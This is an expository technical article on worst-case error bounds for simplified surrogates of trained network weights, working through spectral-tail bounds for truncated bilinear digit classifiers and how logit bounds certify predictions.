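# Worst-case error bounds for simplified surrogates of trained network weights

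## What it means to bound a simplified network's error on every input

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output by passing lists of numbers through a series of layers. A typical layer multiplies its input vector x by a matrix W of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and then applies a simple nonlinear function φ (the activation function) to each entry of the result. The layer computes φ(Wx), often with a constant vector added before φ. A common choice of φ is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Large networks have billions of weights, and nobody can tell what such a network does by looking at the weights.

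Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reverse-engineer trained networks into understandable parts. They often study a surrogate instead of the network itself. A surrogate is a simpler function, built from the trained weights, that is meant to describe the network or one of its layers. Findings about the surrogate apply to the network only to the extent that the two agree. A worst-case error bound limits how much they can differ on any input in a stated set, including inputs that nobody has tried.

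### Four ways to simplify a layer

A truncated eigendecomposition writes a symmetric matrix as a sum of patterns (eigenvectors), each with its own strength (eigenvalue), and drops the weak ones. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) did this to image classifiers in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* and judged the result by test accuracy. A low-rank approximation does much the same for any matrix W, symmetric or not, by replacing it with a matrix whose outputs are all combinations of a few fixed vectors. A pruned subnetwork keeps some weights, neurons or attention heads and deletes the others or freezes them at constant values. Interpretability researchers call such a subnetwork a circuit when they think it drives a particular behavior. A polynomial surrogate keeps the matrices and replaces the activation function with a polynomial, which is easier to analyze.

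All four discard something on the assumption that it hardly matters. In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, a research agenda that borrows from statistical physics, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) list pruning and spectral truncation among the methods that make this assumption. They want interpretability tools to guarantee limits on the influence of whatever the tools discard.

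### Average error and worst-case error

Write f for the network and g for the surrogate. A worst case makes sense only relative to an input domain X, the set of inputs that the claim covers. The worst-case error is

sup ‖f(x) − g(x)‖ over all x in X,

where the double bars measure length and "sup", the supremum, is the smallest number that the difference never exceeds. The average error puts an expectation in place of the supremum: draw x from a stated distribution, usually the one behind the test data, and take the mean difference.

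Interpretability research mostly measures a surrogate's average error. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), which treats explanations in general as surrogate models, defines their error as an expected value over a distribution of questions about the network. Worst-case definitions are more recent. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) requires a circuit's output to stay within a tolerance δ of the full network's output at every point of a continuous region, such as a small ball around each of several images. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) sets the same kind of condition for the sparse stand-ins that researchers fit to language-model layers, and notes that these are usually evaluated only on clean data. The stand-ins are separately trained networks, but the same definition applies to simplifications of the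 original weights.

The two kinds of error can be far apart even in a toy layer. Suppose the layer has two inputs, each between −1 and 1, and computes (2x₁, 10x₂). In the data, x₁ is always 1 or −1, while x₂ is 0 except in one example out of a thousand, where it is also 1 or −1. A surrogate can keep only one of the two inputs.

| Surrogate | Average error on the data | Worst-case error on the domain |
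|---|---|---|
| Keeps x₁: (2x₁, 0) | 0.01 | 10 |
| Keeps x₂: (0, 10x₂) | 2 | 2 |

Anyone choosing by average error would keep x₁ and report a nearly perfect fit, as would anyone using principal component analysis, which ranks directions by how much the data vary along them. But this surrogate has an error of 10 on one example in a thousand, five times the size of everything it kept. The other surrogate is wrong on every example, but its worst-case error is one fifth as large. Which one is better depends on what the surrogate is for, and more test data from the same source would not settle it.

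Real training produces directions like x₂. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) considers data that lie in a low-dimensional subspace, and shows that standard gradient methods leave the network with large gradients in directions orthogonal to the data. A small step off the subspace can then change the output a lot. This happens because a gradient step moves a neuron's incoming weights only along the training inputs, so any initial random component orthogonal to the data stays. Smaller starting weights or a penalty on large weights reduce the problem.

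Low-variance directions can matter on ordinary inputs too. For one small network in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), a surrogate that kept two principal components preserved an easy feature perfectly, but a harder feature the network had also learned stayed at chance accuracy until the surrogate kept at least four.

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, looked for the same problem in small transformers, the architecture behind language models. They trained two-layer transformers to match brackets, then simplified the second layer by projecting the vectors that determine its attention to earlier symbols onto as few as four dimensions. On familiar bracket structures, the simplified model made the same prediction as the original nearly 100% of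 the time. On structures absent from training, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model's predictions differed considerably. A different simplification, which forced all attention onto a single symbol, slightly outperformed the original on deeply nested brackets. This surrogate also misdescribes the network, because it would lead a researcher to expect abilities that the network lacks.

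Sampled data is least useful for detecting a mechanism that someone has deliberately hidden. In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier of house-number digits to answer "9" whenever a small black diamond appeared in the image. Comparing the network's behavior on clean images before and after the change did not reveal it. Their similarity measure, which they compute from the weights without any data, detected the change. But the measure is still an average over random Gaussian inputs, so two networks with a nearly perfect score can differ greatly on a small set of inputs.

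### How far a matrix can stretch a vector

When a surrogate changes nothing but a matrix, linear algebra gives the worst case before the nonlinearity exactly. Let Ŵ be the simplified matrix and E = W − Ŵ the part it discards. The error on input x is Ex. The spectral norm of E, written ‖E‖, is the largest factor by which E can stretch a vector, so

‖Ex‖ ≤ ‖E‖ · ‖x‖,

and some direction x makes the two sides equal.

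The singular value decomposition shows where this factor comes from. It breaks any matrix into a rotation (possibly with a reflection), a separate stretch along each axis, and another rotation. The stretch factors, sorted from largest to smallest, are the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, and since rotations preserve length, the spectral norm is σ₁. The number of nonzero singular values is the rank. For a symmetric matrix, the singular values are the absolute values of the eigenvalues, so the same reasoning covers its truncated eigendecomposition.

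The obvious way to get a matrix of rank k is to keep the k largest singular values and set the others, the spectral tail, to zero. E then contains only the tail, whose largest singular value is σₖ₊₁, so the spectral-norm error is σₖ₊₁. The Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem, stated in the University of Washington's *521 lecture 11*, establishes that no matrix of rank k achieves a smaller spectral-norm error.

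The proof, in course notes from TTIC, a computer science institute in Chicago, counts dimensions. Let W act on vectors with n entries. A competing matrix of rank k sends a subspace of at least n − k dimensions to zero. The k + 1 directions that W stretches most span a subspace of k + 1 dimensions. The two dimensions add up to at least n + 1, but the whole space has only n, so the subspaces share a nonzero vector. The competing matrix sends this vector to zero, while W stretches it by a factor of at least σₖ₊₁.

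The best rank-one surrogate of the diagonal matrix with entries 5, 3 and 1 keeps only the 5. The discarded part has entries 0, 3 and 1, so its spectral norm, which is the largest error on any input of length 1, is 3. The input (0, 1, 0) reaches this error, because the original matrix sends it to (0, 3, 0) and the surrogate sends it to zero. Keeping both the 5 and the 3 reduces the worst-case error to 1. If inputs of length 1 are spread evenly over all directions, the rank-one surrogate's root-mean-square error is √((9 + 1)/3), or about 1.8. This is not far from the worst case of 3 because the inputs favor no direction. The toy layer had a gap between average and worst-case error because its data had almost no x₂ component.

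Bounding the error after a nonlinearity requires knowing how much the nonlinearity can enlarge it. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard definition, in which a function has Lipschitz bound K if the distance between any two outputs is at most K times the distance between their inputs. The smallest such K is the Lipschitz constant. For a matrix, it equals the spectral norm. For a ReLU, it is 1 because a ReLU never increases the distance between two numbers, so an error of at most σₖ₊₁‖x‖ before the ReLU is still at most σₖ₊₁‖x‖ after it. The error may shrink considerably, because the ReLU maps all negative numbers to 0.

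### Where the limit on inputs comes from

The factor ‖x‖ matters because doubling the input to a linear layer doubles the error. The worst-case error over all vectors is therefore infinite unless the surrogate is identical to the original. Over vectors of length at most R, it is finite, and for the best rank-k surrogate it equals σₖ₊₁R. With polynomial surrogates the error can grow even faster: the gap between a quadratic and a ReLU grows quadratically for large inputs, so a quadratic can approximate a ReLU only on a limited interval.

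For images, the limit on length comes from the range of pixel values. A grayscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, each between 0 and 1, is a vector of 784 entries, so its Euclidean length is at most √784 = 28.

Inside a transformer, normalization limits the length of vectors. Layer normalization subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation and multiplies each entry by a learned number, the gain. *Sphere Retraction Normalizations* (2026) explains that the outputs lie on a sphere of radius √d before the gain is applied, where d is the number of entries. Unequal gains deform the sphere into an ellipsoid. RMSNorm, a variant that skips the subtraction, puts vectors on a sphere of the same radius. In GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model with d = 768, the radius is about 27.7. The length of a vector leaving the normalization step is at most the radius times the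 largest gain, plus the length of the constant vector that the layer adds at the end.

*Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* (2026) proves, for each token, that layer normalization caps the size of the vector passed to the next layer, however large the incoming vector is. It also shows that the Lipschitz constant of layer normalization is at most the largest gain divided by √ε, where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. When ε is 0.00001, a common setting, this bound is about 316 times the largest gain. Normalization may therefore still magnify a small error if the entries of the incoming vector are nearly equal.

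Language models read tokens (words or pieces of words) from a fixed list, so the number of possible inputs of a given length is finite, and one can check the error on every input if there are few enough. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used 64 tokens and sequences of length four. This gives 64⁴ inputs, or about 16.8 million, which is few enough to run them all. With 50,000 tokens, there are about 6 × 10¹⁸ sequences of length four, which is too many to run.

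When no global limit on the inputs is useful, researchers restrict them to a local region. Ladner and Althoff collect the synonyms of each word in a sentence and take the smallest convex region containing the vectors that represent them. The cube of all pixel values includes images of pure static, and a bound over the cube must allow for them. A small region around one sentence avoids this problem, but a bound over that region guarantees nothing about sentences outside it.

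### True, tight, and small enough to matter

An error bound needs a proof, because tests can reveal a violation but can't show that none exists. In *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers*, Basu, Basu and Deb (2026) wrote their proofs for individual weight matrices in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. They also compared the bound with the actual error about 4.7 million times across three language models and found no violations. They note that the mathematics already ruled violations out, so the comparison tested only their code.

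A bound is tight if it is close to the actual worst-case error. Basu and colleagues call the inequality ‖Ex‖ ≤ ‖E‖ · ‖x‖ tight, which is true over all vectors of a given length, because at least one of them makes the two sides equal. But real sentences may never produce a vector in that direction, in which case the bound is loose for the inputs people care about.

The actual worst-case error for a whole network is usually unknown. Deciding whether two networks stay within a given tolerance of each other over an input set is coNP-complete, according to *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024). Roughly, this means that a counterexample is easy to check once found, but no known method can efficiently rule out counterexamples in every case. Researchers therefore estimate the worst-case error using lower and upper limits. Ladner and Althoff get a lower limit by searching for bad inputs, and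 an upper limit by using a verifier, a program that encloses all possible outputs. In GPT-2, the upper limit rose in later layers. That alone might have meant only that the limit was getting looser, but the lower limit rose too, so the surrogates really were getting worse.

A bound is vacuous if it is true but too loose to rule anything out. Gross and colleagues give the extreme example of a proof that a model's accuracy is at least zero. Newhouse and colleagues trained a transformer with 145 million parameters under explicit limits on its weights, and matching an ordinary model's accuracy required a Lipschitz bound of 10²⁶⁴. The largest activation they saw on a batch of 393,000 tokens was 160. They had calculated the bound by multiplying and adding the limits for individual components, and such products tend to loosen with depth. *BALF* (2025), a method for compressing networks with low-rank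 matrices, acknowledges the same problem with its own bound.

A bound's tightness does not determine its usefulness. For the toy surrogate that dropped x₂, a bound of 10 is exact, but it shows that the surrogate is too inaccurate to use. A bound a hundred times larger than the true worst-case error may still be useful if it is small compared with the margin, the gap between the network's highest and second-highest scores.

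## Keeping the largest eigenvectors of a bilinear digit classifier

Linear algebra gives the exact worst-case error of a truncated bilinear layer, even though the layer is nonlinear. For a layer that ends in a ReLU, the spectral norm gives only an upper limit on a surrogate's error. Pearce and colleagues trained small bilinear networks to recognize handwritten digits, and their results make it possible to compare an exact worst case with the accuracy figures that interpretability researchers usually report.

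### From products to squares

A bilinear layer multiplies its input x by two weight matrices, W and V, and then multiplies the two resulting vectors entry by entry:

g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx),

where ⊙ stands for the entrywise product. The design comes from the gated linear unit, a common component of language models, which computes (Wx) ⊙ σ(Vx) with some activation function σ. A bilinear layer leaves σ out. It is still nonlinear, because doubling the input quadruples the output.

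Each entry of g(x) is the product of two weighted sums of the inputs. Multiplying out such a product gives a weighted sum of terms xᵢxⱼ, one for each pair of inputs. A classifier's logit for one digit is in turn a weighted sum of the entries of g(x), so it also consists of terms xᵢxⱼ. Collecting their coefficients in a matrix Q, which Pearce and colleagues call an interaction matrix, gives

logit = xᵀQx.

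The matrix Q need not be symmetric at first. But xᵢxⱼ equals xⱼxᵢ, so only the sum of the two coefficients Qᵢⱼ and Qⱼᵢ matters, and replacing each by their average leaves the logit unchanged on every input. After this step Q is symmetric. It therefore has real eigenvalues λᵢ and perpendicular eigenvectors vᵢ of length 1, and the logit becomes

xᵀQx = λ₁(v₁·x)² + λ₂(v₂·x)² + … + λₙ(vₙ·x)².

A layer that computes x₁x₂ has a symmetric matrix with zeros on the diagonal and ½ in the other two entries. Its eigenvalues are ½ and −½, with eigenvectors along (1, 1) and (1, −1), so the layer decomposes as x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)². Dropping the negative term would leave a surrogate that outputs ¼ on the input (1, 0), where the layer outputs 0.

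No term mixes two eigenvectors, so each one's contribution to the logit can be studied separately. A term with a positive eigenvalue can only raise the logit, and one with a negative eigenvalue can only lower it. Because of the square, x and −x have the same effect. When an eigenvector has both positive and negative pixels, its term is large for an image that overlaps strongly with only one group and small for an image that overlaps with both.

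### The exact error of a truncated spectrum

Number the eigenvalues by magnitude, largest first, and build a surrogate from the first k terms. Its error on input x is the sum of the terms it leaves out:

e(x) = λₖ₊₁(vₖ₊₁·x)² + … + λₙ(vₙ·x)².

No eigenvalue in this sum exceeds |λₖ₊₁| in magnitude. The squares (vᵢ·x)² are the squared components of x along perpendicular directions, so by Pythagoras they add up to at most ‖x‖². For every input of length at most R, therefore,

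|e(x)| ≤ |λₖ₊₁| · ‖x‖² ≤ R²|λₖ₊₁|.

The input R·vₖ₊₁, which points along the first discarded eigenvector, turns both inequalities into equalities, so the worst-case error is exactly R²|λₖ₊₁|. This spectral-tail bound differs from the bound for a linear layer only in having R² instead of R.

No other sum of k squared terms has a smaller worst-case error. For a symmetric matrix E, the largest value of |xᵀEx| over inputs of length 1 equals the spectral norm of E, so the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem applies here too.

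Suppose Q has the eigenvalues 4, −3, 1 and 0.5.

| Eigenvalues kept | Worst-case error, length at most 1 | Worst-case error, length at most 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 12 |
| 4, −3 | 1 | 4 |
| 4, −3, 1 | 0.5 | 2 |

If the eigenvalues 4 and −3 are kept, adding up the discarded ones overestimates the worst-case error at 1.5, because an input of length 1 cannot point fully along two perpendicular directions at once.

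The signs of the discarded eigenvalues provide information that the bound doesn't use. If the surrogate keeps only the eigenvalue 4, the layer's output minus the surrogate's lies between −3 and 1 on inputs of length 1. If it keeps 4 and −3, both discarded eigenvalues are positive, so the surrogate never overestimates the output. Adding 0.75 times the squared length of the discarded part of x to the surrogate then reduces the worst-case error from 1 to 0.25, because the eigenvalues of the error become 0.25 and −0.25. This correction requires no extra eigenvectors, since the squared length is ‖x‖² minus the squared components already computed.

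The bound limits the absolute error but does little to limit the relative error on inputs where the logit is small. At the third eigenvector, the layer outputs 1 and the uncorrected surrogate outputs 0, a relative error of 100%. The same absolute error would be only 25% of a logit of 4, which the layer can reach on other inputs.

Inputs often lie mostly in the directions that the surrogate keeps. If at most a fraction ρ of an input's squared length lies in discarded directions, the same derivation gives

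|e(x)| ≤ ρR²|λₖ₊₁|.

With 4 and −3 kept, R = 1 and ρ = 0.05, the worst case shrinks from 1 to 0.05. This smaller bound is also exact, because an input with 5% of its squared length along the third eigenvector and the rest along the first reaches it. Calculating ρ for an image from the kept eigenvectors gives a guarantee for that image. A guarantee for all future images is harder because it requires a proof that ρ stays small for all of them, and measuring ρ on test images shows only that it was small for those images.

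### Worst inputs and random inputs

In high dimensions the worst input can be very unusual. For example, suppose a surrogate for a layer with 512 input dimensions keeps 12 eigenvectors, and the 500 discarded eigenvalues all have magnitude 0.1, half of them positive and half negative. The worst-case error on inputs of length 1 is then 0.1.

Now draw the input at random, with all directions equally likely. About 98% of its squared length (500/512) falls in the discarded directions, so the correction with ρ barely helps. But the positive and negative terms almost cancel. The mean error is 0, and its standard deviation is

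√(2 · 500 · 0.1² / (512 · 514)) ≈ 0.006,

one sixteenth of the worst case. Even an error of 0.05, half the bound, would be about eight standard deviations out.

This depends entirely on the signs of the discarded eigenvalues. If all 500 were +0.1, the spectral-tail bound would still be 0.1, but a typical random input would have an error of about 0.098. Two surrogates with the same worst-case error can therefore have typical errors that differ by a factor of 16.

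The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries, determines the typical error when positive and negative eigenvalues balance. For a symmetric matrix, it equals the square root of the sum of squared eigenvalues, here √5 or about 2.24. Multiplying it by √2 and dividing by the number of dimensions gives 0.006 again. The norm is also a valid worst-case bound, but it is 22 times too large. The spectral norm is the right measure for the worst case because it depends only on the largest discarded eigenvalue.

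A single eigenvector's term is hard to trigger by chance. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins et al., 2026) compares a detector that fires when (w·x)² exceeds a threshold with one that fires when w·x does, for random inputs of length 1. The squared detector fires far less often, and the gap widens exponentially with the number of dimensions. Images are not random directions, though, because strokes and edges make neighboring pixels vary together, and an attacker can choose an input to trigger the term.

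The Gaussian-averaged similarity score of Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues can also be high even when the surrogate fails badly on rare inputs. For the matrix with eigenvalues 4, −3, 1 and 0.5 and its two-term surrogate, the score is 0.96 out of 1, yet the surrogate gives zero for some input where the matrix gives a nonzero output.

### Ten logits, a bias and a whole tensor

A digit classifier has ten logits, each with its own matrix Q and its own eigenvectors. Truncating them separately gives ten bounds, each of them exact. To limit the length of the whole vector of errors, one can combine the bounds by Pythagoras:

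‖error vector‖ ≤ R² · √(τ₁² + … + τ₁₀²),

where τₐ is the magnitude of the largest eigenvalue discarded for digit a. If every τₐ is 0.1, this comes to 0.32R². The combined bound is usually not exact, since one input would have to be the worst for all ten digits at once. Suppose a layer has just two logits, and truncation removes x₁² from one and x₂² from the other. The combined bound on inputs of length 1 is √2, but the error vector never gets longer than 1.

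The exact worst-case error in the ten logits taken together is R² times the largest spectral norm among all combinations u₁E₁ + … + u₁₀E₁₀, where Eₐ is the part discarded for digit a and u is a vector of length 1. Finding it requires a search over u. The error in the gap between logits a and b is xᵀ(Eₐ − E_b)x, so its worst case is R²‖Eₐ − E_b‖, which can be computed without a search. This is also the quantity needed to certify a predicted class.

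Biases make a smaller difference. With constant vectors b and c, the layer computes (Wx + b) ⊙ (Vx + c), which adds linear and constant terms to the products of pairs of inputs. Appending a 1 to the input makes the layer purely quadratic again, with one more input dimension. The spectral-tail bound for this larger layer is (R² + 1)|λₖ₊₁|.

This bound still holds, but it may no longer be exact, because the last entry of the extended input is always 1. The error can reach the bound only if the first discarded eigenvector, scaled to length √(R² + 1), ends in 1 or −1. For images of 28 by 28 pixels, R is 28. If the discarded part is λx₁², the true worst case is 784λ and the bound is 785λ. If the discarded part is just the constant λ, the true error is λ everywhere and the bound is 785 times too large. Standard algorithms for maximizing a quadratic function over a ball can find the exact worst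 case.

One can also simplify all outputs together. Stacking the matrices Q for the different outputs gives a tensor, a three-dimensional array. Pearce and colleagues flatten it into a matrix with one row per output and one column per pair of inputs, then take its singular value decomposition. This is a simple form of higher-order SVD. Each component has a singular value σᵢ, a direction in the space of outputs and an interaction matrix qᵢ with Frobenius norm 1. In one of their digit classifiers, the strongest component separated 1, 4 and 7, which all have a strong upright stroke, from digits dominated by horizontal strokes, especially 5.

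Keeping the r strongest components gives the bound

‖error vector‖ ≤ σᵣ₊₁R².

The proof treats the products xᵢxⱼ as one long vector, which has length ‖x‖², and applies the bound for linear layers. The bound is often loose because most vectors of that length are not the products of any input. For example, if the surrogate leaves out a single component whose matrix has 100 eigenvalues of ±0.1, the matrix has Frobenius norm 1, but on an input of length 1 the component contributes at most 0.1 times its singular value, so the bound is ten times too large. Decomposing each discarded qᵢ into eigenvectors gives the alternative limit R²√(Σσᵢ²‖qᵢ‖²), and one can use whichever is smaller.

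### What happened on digits and clothing

Pearce and colleagues trained networks on MNIST, which contains 70,000 small grayscale images of handwritten digits, and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images. Each network had an embedding matrix that turned the pixels into a shorter vector, one bilinear layer, and an output matrix that produced ten logits. Most of the networks had no biases, and omitting them did not hurt performance. During training, the researchers added Gaussian noise to the images and penalized large weights (weight decay).

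Mapping an eigenvector back to pixels through the embedding matrix shows what it responds to. For digits, the top positive eigenvectors look like a typical example of the digit or one of its strokes. The first two for the digit 5 detect its horizontal top stroke at different positions, and the next two detect its lower part. Negative eigenvectors tend to detect strokes that would turn the digit into another one. In Fashion-MNIST, the top eigenvectors detect edges, such as the gap between trouser legs. Networks trained from different random starting weights had similar top eigenvectors, with cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9, so these patterns recur across training runs.

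Only a small fraction of the 512 eigenvalues for a digit are far from zero, but the largest ones decrease gradually in magnitude. For the digit 5, the four strongest positive and four strongest negative eigenvalues range from 0.10 to 0.18 in magnitude. A surrogate that keeps seven of these eight is poor by the worst-case standard, because its error can reach about 0.10R² while the logit never exceeds 0.18R² in magnitude.

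The truncated classifier is an excellent surrogate when judged by accuracy. *Weight-based Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, 2024), an earlier version of the work, reports that keeping ten eigenvectors per digit in a network of width 300 lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. The loss shrank roughly exponentially with the number of eigenvectors kept. The later paper puts the loss from keeping only a handful at 0.01%, a net change of one image in MNIST's test set of 10,000. Narrower networks needed fewer eigenvectors.

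These figures are measurements on data, not worst-case bounds. Accuracy can change only when the top class changes for some image, and images that become wrong can offset images that become right. More importantly, test images may have only small components along the directions that truncation removes, like x₂ in the toy layer. Pearce and colleagues do not derive a worst-case bound, but they suggest that one could "plausibly prove bounds on a layer's outputs" from the weights a circuit leaves out. The spectral-tail bound does this for a single bilinear layer.

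Applying the bound to one of their networks also requires choosing R, which here limits the length of the embedded image. Folding the embedding matrix into Q gives a quadratic form in the pixels and an exact bound over all pixel vectors of a given length. The largest possible length is again 28, but Pearce and colleagues give the norm of an average digit as about 0.3, apparently a root-mean-square value per pixel, which corresponds to a length of about 8.4. Since the bound grows with the square of the length, limiting the domain to inputs no longer than an average digit makes the bound about 11 times smaller. This smaller domain still includes vectors with negative pixels, which no image has. Most eigenvectors have entries of both signs, so the worst-case input is generally not an image.

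The bound and the accuracy agree better in one of Pearce and colleagues' experiments. The task, from a public interpretability challenge, was to label an image "true" if it resembled one particular picture of a 1 or that picture's negative. They decomposed the difference between the "true" and "false" outputs and found one large eigenvalue, 0.19, while the next largest in magnitude was −0.04. A surrogate that keeps only the top eigenvector therefore has a worst-case error of at most about a fifth of the largest value that eigenvector's term can take. That eigenvector computes the intended similarity, and the weaker ones seem to fit quirks of the training images. This network did need biases, because it had to compare the similarity with a threshold.

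#### Noise and the number of eigenvectors

A training method that concentrates a network's behavior in fewer eigenvectors would make the bound smaller at a given k. Pearce and colleagues give conflicting accounts of whether input noise does this. They write in the main text that more noise produces a lower-rank spectrum, but report in the appendix that noise increases the number of important eigenvectors and that weight decay reduces that number.

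The appendix's account deserves more weight because it includes a measurement. For each spectrum, it divides the square of the sum of the eigenvalues' magnitudes by the sum of their squares. Ten equal eigenvalues score 10, and the example of 4, −3, 1 and 0.5 scores 2.75. Noise clearly cleaned up the eigenvectors, which without it put large weights on a few outlying pixels near the edge of the image. Test accuracy rose from 97.6% without noise to 98.1% with moderate noise, and fell to 97.2% at the strongest level.

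#### Adversarial masks built from the weights

Pearce and colleagues also used the eigenvectors to find a mask, a pattern that makes the network misread an image as a chosen digit when added to the pixels. An eigenvector for that digit overlaps with other eigenvectors, so they took the ten strongest positive eigenvectors and used the pseudoinverse, a generalization of the matrix inverse, to find a mask that has a dot product of 1 with the chosen eigenvector and 0 with the other nine. Finding the mask required no training and no runs of the network.

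Masks for the digit 3 lowered accuracy much more than the same masks with their pixels shuffled, and many of the misclassified images were labeled as 3s. The masks do not look like a 3. For a network trained without noise, a mask confined to the outer edge of the image also worked, although fewer than 1% of images have anything in those pixels.

The result supports using the eigenvectors to describe the network, since they predicted its behavior on images unlike the training data. But it does not test the truncation, because the masks use the strongest eigenvectors. A truncated surrogate keeps these, so the masks should fool it in much the same way. A mask designed to expose the truncation error would point along the first discarded eigenvector. If an image has component c in that direction, adding a step of length δ changes the surrogate's error by λₖ₊₁(2cδ + δ²), and the spectral-tail bound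 limits the size of the error.

### Bilinear and tensor networks since 2024

Research on such networks is still sparse. The survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) describes interpretability as the least developed application it covers, apart from tokenization (splitting text into units). In most of the newer work, researchers either try to make bilinear networks more competitive or extend the decomposition beyond one layer.

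*Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (Abohwo and Mosen, 2025) puts an activation function back into the gate. The resulting network reached 86.2% on Fashion-MNIST, against 84.6% for a bilinear one, and the two were practically equal on MNIST. Its most important eigenvectors had cosine similarities of about 0.95 with those of a bilinear network. But the logit is no longer xᵀQx, so even keeping every eigenvector gives only an approximation. With the paper's settings, the gate turns an input of 10 into about 1.7 and never outputs more than 2. The network's logits therefore grow at most in proportion to the length of the input, while the quadratic form built from the same weights grows with its square. The spectral-tail bound covers only the error from truncation, and the error from ignoring the activation function can be much larger.

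*Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias* (Nema, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to think that the terms of the decomposition correspond to things the network learned separately. In its analysis, each component's strength approaches its target at its own rate during training, unaffected by the others. The analysis assumes that training minimizes the squared distance between Q and a fixed target matrix, and that the learned matrix lines up with the target's singular vectors from the start. A classifier trained on labeled images has no such target matrix, so the argument is only suggestive for digits. The spectral-tail bound holds for any weights, so it doesn't need these assumptions.

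In *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025) come closest to a guarantee for a deeper network. They stacked three bilinear layers to classify photographs of house numbers and reached about 85% accuracy. Decomposing each layer separately revealed no simple structure. Their algorithm instead ranks a layer's internal dimensions by their effect on the whole network's tensor, and it could remove about 70% of the dimensions without losing accuracy.

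Dooms and colleagues also state an error bound. For any chosen ε, removing few enough dimensions keeps the Frobenius norm of the change below ε times the norm of the original tensor. One can turn this into a worst-case bound on the outputs, but that bound grows with the eighth power of the input's length (including the appended 1), because three bilinear layers compute a polynomial of degree up to 8. Doubling the length makes the bound 256 times larger. Like the Frobenius norm of a single matrix, the bound also adds up many small discarded terms that no single input can trigger together. Dooms and colleagues leave the effect on the network's loss, the quantity that training minimizes, to future work.

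## From a bound on the logits to a guaranteed prediction

A classifier's users usually see only the class it picks, so a surrogate that picks the same class can be good enough for them even if its logits are somewhat off. A bound on the error in the logits can guarantee that the surrogate picks the same class for many inputs, though not all.

### The margin rule

Suppose that on some input, every logit of the surrogate is within e of the network's. Let a be the class with the surrogate's highest logit and b any other class. The network's logit for a can be lower than the surrogate's by at most e, and its logit for b can be higher by at most e, so the gap between a and b is at most 2e smaller in the network. If the surrogate's margin, the gap between its two highest logits, is greater than 2e, then a also has the highest logit in the network, and both predict the same class.

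Suppose a surrogate's two highest logits are 5.0 and 4.1, a margin of 0.9. If the error bound e on each logit is 0.4, the network's logit for the first class is at least 4.6 and its other logits are at most 4.5, so both must predict the first class. If e is 0.5, the network's logits could be 4.5 and 4.6, and it might predict the second class. However, the bound is usually larger than the actual error, so the two often agree on inputs where the bound doesn't guarantee agreement.

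Some bounds limit the Euclidean length of the whole vector of logit errors. A margin above √2·e is then enough, because the most damaging error vector of length e lowers one logit by e/√2 and raises another by the same amount. In the example, a Euclidean bound of 0.5 guarantees agreement, since the margin exceeds √2 · 0.5, or about 0.71. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with built-in limits on their sensitivity, gives a formula for the factor that multiplies e under each of a family of norms. The factor is 2 for the largest single error, √2 for Euclidean length and 1 for the sum of absolute errors. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) shows that these factors cannot be improved in general.

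The same bound limits the change in probabilities. A network usually computes a class's log-probability as its logit minus the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits. If every logit changes by at most e, each term changes by at most e, so the log-probability changes by at most 2e. With e = 0.4, no probability can grow or shrink by more than a factor of exp(0.8), or about 2.2. This holds for any number of classes, even when the margin is too small to guarantee the prediction.

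### Bounding the gap between two logits

The margin rule allows for the worst possible errors in two logits at once, in opposite directions, but often no single input produces both. A sharper test bounds the error in the gap between the two logits directly. If the surrogate's logit for its top class a exceeds its logit for every other class b by more than the bound for that pair, the network also chooses a. An exact bound for a pair is never larger than the sum of the two separate bounds.

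For the quadratic digit classifier, truncation changes the gap between logits a and b by at most ‖x‖² · ‖Eₐ − E_b‖, where Eₐ and E_b are the matrices that truncation discards from the two logits. Suppose Eₐ is diagonal with entries 0.5 and 0.1, and E_b is diagonal with entries 0.5 and 0. Each has a largest eigenvalue of 0.5, so the separate bounds add up to 1.0 on inputs of length 1. But most of the error cancels in the difference Eₐ − E_b, which has diagonal entries 0 and 0.1, so the gap on these inputs is off by at most 0.1. If E_b were −Eₐ, nothing would cancel, and the pairwise test would be no better than the separate bounds.

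Ten digits form 45 pairs, and one can calculate all 45 bounds in advance. Each new image then requires only nine comparisons.

With two classes, the prediction depends only on the difference between their logits, so it makes sense to truncate this difference instead of the two logits, as Pearce and colleagues did in their "true" or "false" task. By the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem, this gives the smallest worst-case error in the difference for a given number of eigenvectors. With ten classes, truncating each of the 45 pairwise differences separately can produce contradictions. The surrogate may rank 3 above 5, 5 above 8, and 8 above 3, because the truncated differences no longer come from a single set of ten logits.

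### Why brightness does not matter

If a quadratic classifier has no biases, doubling an image's brightness multiplies both the logits and the truncation error by four. The ratio of margin to error stays the same, so whether the test guarantees a prediction depends only on the input's direction.

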